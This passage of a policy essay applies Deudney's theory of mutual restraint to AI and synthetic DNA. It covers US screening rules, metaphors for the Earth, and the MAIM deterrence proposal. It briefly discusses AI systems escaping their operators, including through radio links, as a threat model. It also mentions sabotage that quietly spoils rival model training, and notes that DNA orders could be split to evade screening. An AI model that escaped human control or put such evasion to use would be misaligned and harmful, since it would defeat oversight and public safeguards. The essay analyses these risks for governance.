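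Deudney would probably see a misfit here, with officials using tools made for another age. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) instead attributes the approach to this administration's general preference for broad executive discretion and its habit of bypassing ordinary rulemaking. Axios' *AI+ Government* likewise describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions from an administration that had rescinded its predecessor's AI requirements. If they are right, some of the improvisation was a choice, because officials could have used the ordinary rulemaking process but did not want to. That would be a political failure, but it would not show that the technology had outrun the institutions.

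Institutional lag is easier to find between countries. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, described eight years of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. Most countries favoured rules, but by the end of 2021 the governments had found almost no common ground and barely managed to agree on ten more days of discussion for the following year. Trager's explanation is that arms control rarely happens when it limits the power of the powerful. The bans on biological and chemical weapons were easier because some strong states thought those weapons less effective than others they already had. Few governments think that about AI, so the Manchester Compact is harder than anything Washington did in June.

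### Who checks orders for synthetic DNA?

Biologists can order DNA by mail from companies that make it to a requested sequence. In 2002, researchers in New York assembled an infectious poliovirus from pieces of DNA they had ordered, which showed that a person might obtain a dangerous virus without a sample of it. The usual remedy is screening, in which the supplier compares each order with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is.

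The American government took eight years to recommend nucleic acid screening, and its 2010 guidance was voluntary. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces what happened next. Companies turned the guidance into industry standards, and the government issued a revised version in 2023, still voluntary. In April 2024 the Biden White House released a framework that made screening a condition of federal research money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, which left the future of screening uncertain.

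The replacement came on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works on nuclear and biological dangers. Scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of the genetic code. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems rather than rely on the suppliers' assurances, and a researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, 25 years after the poliovirus experiment.

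NTI considers it a real improvement on the 2024 framework, partly because it has penalties. It also deals better with benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. New ones will have to run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorized.

The policy's largest gap is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science* magazine, describes specialists' other concerns. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that a buyer could get around the 50-nucleotide threshold by placing many short orders with different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules do not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter a pathogen without synthesizing its DNA from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening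 but doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work in so little time.

Neither poor foresight nor industry resistance explains the delay. The danger was plain in 2002, and the remedy was in an official document by 2010. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the growing momentum for screening partly to industry support for binding rules and a rare bipartisan agreement on national security. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* argues that mandatory screening would help responsible American firms because suppliers that refused to comply would lose access to the world's largest market.

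This makes DNA screening better evidence for Deudney's claim about institutions than anything in the AI record. The style of AI policy in 2026 can be blamed on a single administration, but presidents of both parties contributed to the screening delay. The delay continued even though the danger was known, a remedy was available and the industry was largely willing.

Nobody is known to have carried out an attack with a synthesized virus, but that record is a weak guide to whether voluntary screening will remain good enough if conditions are changing. The absence of an attack may also explain the lack of urgency, because there has been nothing like the fallout that brought parents into the campaign for the 1963 test ban. In June, Wormuth, NTI's president, signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) in favour of mandatory screening. She pointed out that AI now outperforms many virologists with doctorates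 on questions about difficult laboratory skills. Someone who once needed years of training to use a dangerous sequence may come to need much less, which would make the screening of orders more important for preventing an attack.

The new policy can be kept partly up to date, because NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences. But the policy as a whole only has to be reviewed every four years, and four years before the policy's release, OpenAI had not yet launched ChatGPT.

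A later president could also cancel the policy, as Trump did with the 2024 framework. A law would be harder to undo and could cover every supplier, regardless of its customers. Members of both parties have introduced bills in the Senate and the House. The House bill dates from August 31, 2026, and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). NTI wants Congress to pass a merged version of the two bills early in its next term, which begins in January 2027.

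## Which picture of the world should guide the governing of new technologies?

Deudney proposes replacing two pictures of the Earth, as a ship and as a village, with a third. This matters for policy because the picture people hold affects how they try to govern. They look for a captain if they think of the Earth as a ship, or for ways to get along with the neighbours if they think of it as a village. Anyone who drafts a rule for AI or synthetic DNA also assumes something about who can control these technologies.

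### The global village

The phrase "global village" comes from the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan. In *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962), he argued that electromagnetic discoveries had put the whole human family in a single cramped space "resonant with tribal drums". He wrote in *McLuhan Hot and Cool* (1967) that village conditions guarantee "maximal disagreement on all points". He said he didn't approve of the global village and merely thought that people lived in it. People later used the phrase to suggest closeness and community, which is nearly the opposite of what he meant.

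A village needs no captain because its people keep order largely through reputation and the knowledge that they will meet again. Deudney once seriously compared the Earth to a village. He put "global village" in the subtitle of *Bounding Power*, and in the Theory Talks interview he says that interdependence, speed and complexity make the planet resemble the towns and countries that people already know how to govern as republics. He thought that if people treated the Earth as their locality, they would end up adapting arrangements that had worked in smaller places.

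The comparison of the world to a village is weakest for dangerous technology. Villagers can usually work out who set fire to a barn, but investigators may never learn who released a virus or broke into a power company's computers. Deudney's argument for republican government doesn't need the comparison, though, because it depends on people being able to hurt one another, whether or not they feel like neighbours.

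### Spaceship Earth

The idea of the Earth as a vessel was optimistic at first. In 1879 the economist Henry George described a well-provisioned ship whose crew could always find more by opening another hatch. By 1965 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, was describing a little spaceship with vulnerable reserves of air and soil. Roth (2024), in *Spaceship Earth. A total institution*, traces this change from plenty to fragility. In 1966 the economist Kenneth Boulding contrasted a "cowboy economy", which uses up one place and moves on, with a "spaceman economy", which must maintain its existing stock.

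The American designer Buckminster Fuller made the picture of Earth as a spaceship famous. In *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth*, Fuller (1968) treated the planet as a machine that, like a car, needs servicing as a whole, and pointed out that it came without an instruction book. That line impressed Deudney, who took it to mean that people lack something they need, but Fuller thought the omission was deliberate and useful. He argued that because nobody told early humans which red berries were poisonous, they had to find out, and so learned to experiment and anticipate consequences.

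Learning by trial and error works when the errors are small. If one person eats a poisonous berry, the others learn to avoid it. Fuller wrote that people had survived their long ignorance thanks to a big "safety factor" in the ship's design. But a mistake with an engineered virus could kill millions before anyone learned from it. Deudney's reading of the missing manual therefore suits modern technology better than Fuller's.

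A ship also needs someone to steer it. Viewpoint Magazine's *The Tragedy of Spaceship Earth* (2020) identifies social movements, scientific experts and entrepreneurs as three groups that have competed for the job. Fuller favoured computers. He expected politicians who would never give way to each other to give way to a computer, much as airline passengers trust one to land them in fog. But the passengers all want to land, whereas rival governments disagree about where to go, and each would want to know who had programmed the computer. Confidence in steering by experts has faded too. Jasanoff writes in *Knowing Earth* that few people still believe better science and technology will make humans the captains of Spaceship Earth.

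Boulding still liked the metaphor, which he thought conveyed the planet's smallness and the need to avoid destructive conflict among a very mixed crew. But he warned that a metaphor can be dangerous when people mistake it for a model, because metaphors are much more convincing than models.

Roth shows what could happen if people took this picture literally. He borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of a "total institution", such as a prison or a monastery, where people live their whole lives in one place, under one authority and according to one plan. Prisoners sometimes escape and sailors eventually reach a harbour, but nobody can leave the Earth. A government that ran the planet as a ship would therefore control the most total institution in history, and could treat dissent as sabotage.

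Roth doesn't claim that anyone is building such a ship, and some of his parallels are strained. For example, a scheme in Milan gives owners of polluting cars a yearly allowance of kilometres and monitors their driving, but those drivers can still take a train or buy another car. His objection to the picture itself is sound, however, and Deudney has made a similar one. In *Dark Skies*, he warned about life in space colonies and wrote that "ships are never governed as democracies." Peter McCluskey, in Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, replies that eighteenth-century pirate ships were democratic. This is a good counterexample, although pirates could go ashore more easily than space colonists could leave a colony.

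In 1974 the ecologist Garrett Hardin criticized the image of the Earth as a spaceship. He argued that a ship has a captain and the Earth has none, so humanity lives instead in "a number of sovereign lifeboats". A lifeboat built for sixty sinks if it takes in everyone in the water, which Hardin used to argue against food aid and immigration. Roth (2026), in *From Spaceship to Lifeboat*, notes that the astronaut Christina Koch called the Earth a lifeboat after flying around the Moon on Artemis II, and he worries that such language makes it easier to justify deciding who gets left out. Hardin was right that the Earth has no captain, but separate lifeboats are a poor picture of biotechnology, since a country that refuses all immigrants can still catch a virus from its neighbor.

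### A debris mat on a narrowing river

Deudney's alternative picture of the world is "a global debris mat on a narrowing river-of-no-return". He does not explain the parts of this image in the paper's abstract, so any account of them is an interpretation.

After a flood, trees, fence posts and bits of houses can tangle into a mat that floats downstream. The pieces plausibly stand for states, companies and older institutions, which now share a fate they never agreed to share. Nobody designed the mat, and it has no bridge to steer from. The current would stand for accelerating discovery and invention. A river usually speeds up where it narrows and pushes floating things closer together, so the narrowing could stand for both growing violence interdependence and shrinking room to avoid the rocks. "No return" would mean that people cannot get back to the world before nuclear weapons.

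People on such a mat can still tie pieces together or push off from the bank with poles. In a passage of his later book *Dark Skies*, quoted by Perkovich (2022) in *An Inflection Point for Space*, Deudney recommends that humanity stay home and "survival-steer" through the nuclear, climate, cyber, bio and nano revolutions. The verb suits the image well because someone steering this way is trying to get round the next bend, with no particular port in mind.

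"No return" is true of knowledge but less true of how people use it. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, and governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, though people still know how to make both. Smallpox no longer circulates, but scientists have published its genome, so a skilled laboratory might be able to make the virus again.

The river metaphor also leaves out who builds the technology and who profits from it. Unlike a river's flow, AI's progress depends on particular organizations spending money on it. In 2022, companies released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. Picturing everyone as drifting also obscures Drezner's point that every new technology creates winners and losers. Deudney does address power in *Dark Skies*, which Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road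 to Dystopia?*, credits with examining power relations that other writers on space ethics neglect. But someone who knew only the metaphor might conclude that people can adapt to the current and never slow it, although Washington took two AI models off the market for more than two weeks in June 2026.

For AI and biotechnology, the mat is still a better guide than the ship, because nobody is in charge and putting any one government in charge would be dangerous. The ship remains better for climate change, where it helps to ask how much more carbon dioxide a shared atmosphere can take. Neither picture is enough to decide what to do. People on a mat could tie their pieces together or threaten one another with the poles. Choosing between these requires a theory, and Deudney's is mutual restraint.

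### What Deudney would restrain

In *Dark Skies*, Deudney uses "Prometheans" for people who expect technologies such as AI and genetic engineering to transform the human condition. He also observes that the great frontier of the space age has been "intensive and microscopic", a description that fits gene editing and computer chips better than rockets.

Deudney's proposals are more selective than his rhetoric. According to Perkovich, he would dismantle the ballistic missiles that carry nuclear weapons and ban orbiting weapons designed to attack objects in space, but he wants more satellites that monitor the Earth. His plan for asteroids is the most useful model for governing other technologies. A country that can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also be able to push one towards it. Deudney therefore wants the big space powers to develop the capability together and make a verifiable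 agreement not to build it alone.

McCluskey, who counts himself among Deudney's adversaries, objects that Deudney gives little reason to expect better results from his own policies and seems "mostly blind or indifferent" to the benefits of the technologies he fears. McCluskey doubts that arms control will be stable and effective. He thinks greater wealth and longer lives may do more to prevent war, and that the technologies Deudney opposes would probably bring both. He admits the disagreement is hard to resolve, because no known strategy comes close to guaranteeing peace.

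The complaint about benefits is serious. If AI speeds up the discovery of a cancer treatment by five years, a policy that delays AI by five years also has victims, even though nobody can name them. Deudney could reply that a delay causes deaths for a time, whereas a catastrophe could end the chance to correct anything. But this reply depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and he has said that nobody has good grounds for a confident estimate of the likelihood of nuclear war. Milligan makes a related point, that people have no possible futures free of high risk.

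Roy, who thinks someone will develop these technologies anyway, suggests doing the most dangerous research in isolated space laboratories that people could destroy if something escaped. That might work for a microbe, but it would work much less well for AI, because software could escape through any radio link used to send results home.

### Restraining biology

Deudney expects governments to find biological weapons hard to use. He writes in *Dark Skies* that as long as all the adversaries are human, anyone who releases a completely lethal germ risks dying of it. McCluskey answers that smallpox affected the peoples of the Americas very differently from the Europeans who brought it, so a disease need not threaten both sides equally. A vaccine that only one side had could also make the threat unequal. Fear of infecting its own people still restrains a government, but it would not restrain a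 small group whose members are willing to die.

A treaty between states cannot solve this omniviolence problem by itself, because the people who worry Deudney most would never sign one. He also does not want a government that watches everybody.

Deudney's theory is better applied by restraining materials more than people. DNA suppliers, for example, can screen orders without reading their customers' mail. To make the restraints mutual, governments would have to put their own military laboratories under the same checks and let other countries confirm that they had done so. Otherwise each government would suspect the others of using the rules to keep an advantage.

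This kind of restraint only works if nearly every supplier takes part, since a determined buyer needs to find just one that doesn't. It also works better for DNA, which somebody has to manufacture and ship, than for knowledge, because a journal article about making a virus more transmissible can reach everyone in the field overnight.

### Restraining AI

AI also creates the opposite problem, that one organization that succeeds in building advanced models might gain power over everyone else. Training these models takes so many specialized chips that few organizations can do it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare a country that alone had superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They add that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian government impossible to overthrow.

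Deudney's theory is useful here because it treats anarchy and hierarchy as equally dangerous. Someone worried only about concentrated power might want to give every country and company the best AI models, but that would increase the danger from terrorists. Having a single government control all the models might appeal to someone worried only about terrorists, but it would concentrate power further. A negarchic arrangement would keep the number of builders small and have them inspect one another, with courts and legislatures overseeing the inspecting governments. A small group would still hold a lot of power, and countries without advanced AI would have to trust the inspectors.

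Speed is another reason for restraint. Deudney's aim of slowing weapons down might mean requiring a person to approve any cyberattack before an AI system carries it out. No military would want to follow such a rule alone, because an opponent that skipped the approval would act first. The rule would have to bind both sides, and each would have to be able to check that the other was following it. This would be harder than counting missile silos, because inspectors can't easily tell whether a copy of the software still contains the approval step. Chips are easier to count than copies of software, which is why Hendrycks and his co-authors compare them to the uranium of the nuclear age.

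The theory fits loss of human control over AI less well. Mutual restraint works between parties that can make promises and suffer if they break them. An AI system that had escaped its operators might do neither, so the restraint has to apply to the people who would build it. Like radioactive fallout, an escaped system could harm the country that produced it along with everyone else. That gives rivals a common interest in caution, though each may believe that its own engineers are more careful than the others'.

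Other effects lie outside the theory because they involve neither violence nor environmental damage. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI agents could turn capital into labour, so a country's economic power might come to depend on how many chips it owns. A company that replaced its clerks with such agents would use no violence and might pollute very little, but the clerks would lose their income and perhaps their bargaining power for good. Choosing embryos by their genes, whether or not it is right, also threatens no one with violence. Taxes, labour law and medical ethics are more useful here than a theory of arms control.

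### Mutual restraint or threatened sabotage?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose a different way to stop a race for AI dominance. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

Suppose one country tries to build superintelligence before anyone else. If it loses control of the system, every other country is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate the others, perhaps by finding their nuclear submarines or shooting down their missiles. Either outcome is dangerous for its rivals, so they have a reason to threaten sabotage, from cyberattacks that quietly spoil the training of a model to physical attacks on data centres. That threat should deter the first country. Hendrycks and his co-authors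 think the great powers are already in this situation, because sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy.

The best argument for MAIM is that it requires no treaty and very little trust. Years of UN talks on autonomous weapons produced almost nothing, and AI may advance too quickly for another round. Perkovich agrees with Deudney that arms control is necessary, but criticizes him for overlooking how much nuclear deterrence may have reduced conflict among the major powers. He calls deterrence precarious but "an exceptionally powerful restraint" when it works.

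However, MAIM is a less reliable form of deterrence than its nuclear model. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else. Under MAIM, a government must judge when a rival's research has become too dangerous and attack before it succeeds. If it waits too long, the rival may have a system that can defend itself, but if it acts too early, it may bomb a data centre used to design medicines and start the war it hoped to prevent. Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves class setting escalation thresholds and monitoring rival projects as "wicked" problems, which have no clean technical solution.

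The historical examples they give do not settle whether the threat would be believed. They note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both countries got their weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. The United States and China could each retaliate with nuclear weapons if the other attacked its data centres.

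Deudney's best argument against relying on MAIM is his argument about nuclear weapons, that threats of force stop working once violence is abundant and fast. AI could give leaders less time to notice a mistake and more ways to do damage. He would want rivals to agree on limits and inspect each other beforehand, so they would have less need to guess.

The two approaches overlap. To keep MAIM stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend openness about what happens inside data centres, clear communication about escalation, and building the centres far from cities. The first two would fit in an arms control treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues also accept that deterrence won't stop terrorists, and they want to track chips, protect the most advanced models from theft, and have AI companies detect misuse, roughly as DNA suppliers screen orders.

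Mutual restraint needs some way to deal with a government that cheats, and the threat of sabotage might be one. The nuclear powers combined restraint with threats during the Cold War, when they negotiated limits on their missiles but kept enough to retaliate. For AI, governments would first agree on which projects are too dangerous and how to inspect them, and would reserve sabotage for a country that broke the agreement. A government might still lie about what its inspectors had found, but it would have to accuse its rival of breaking a rule that both had accepted, and other countries could examine the evidence before anyone attacked.
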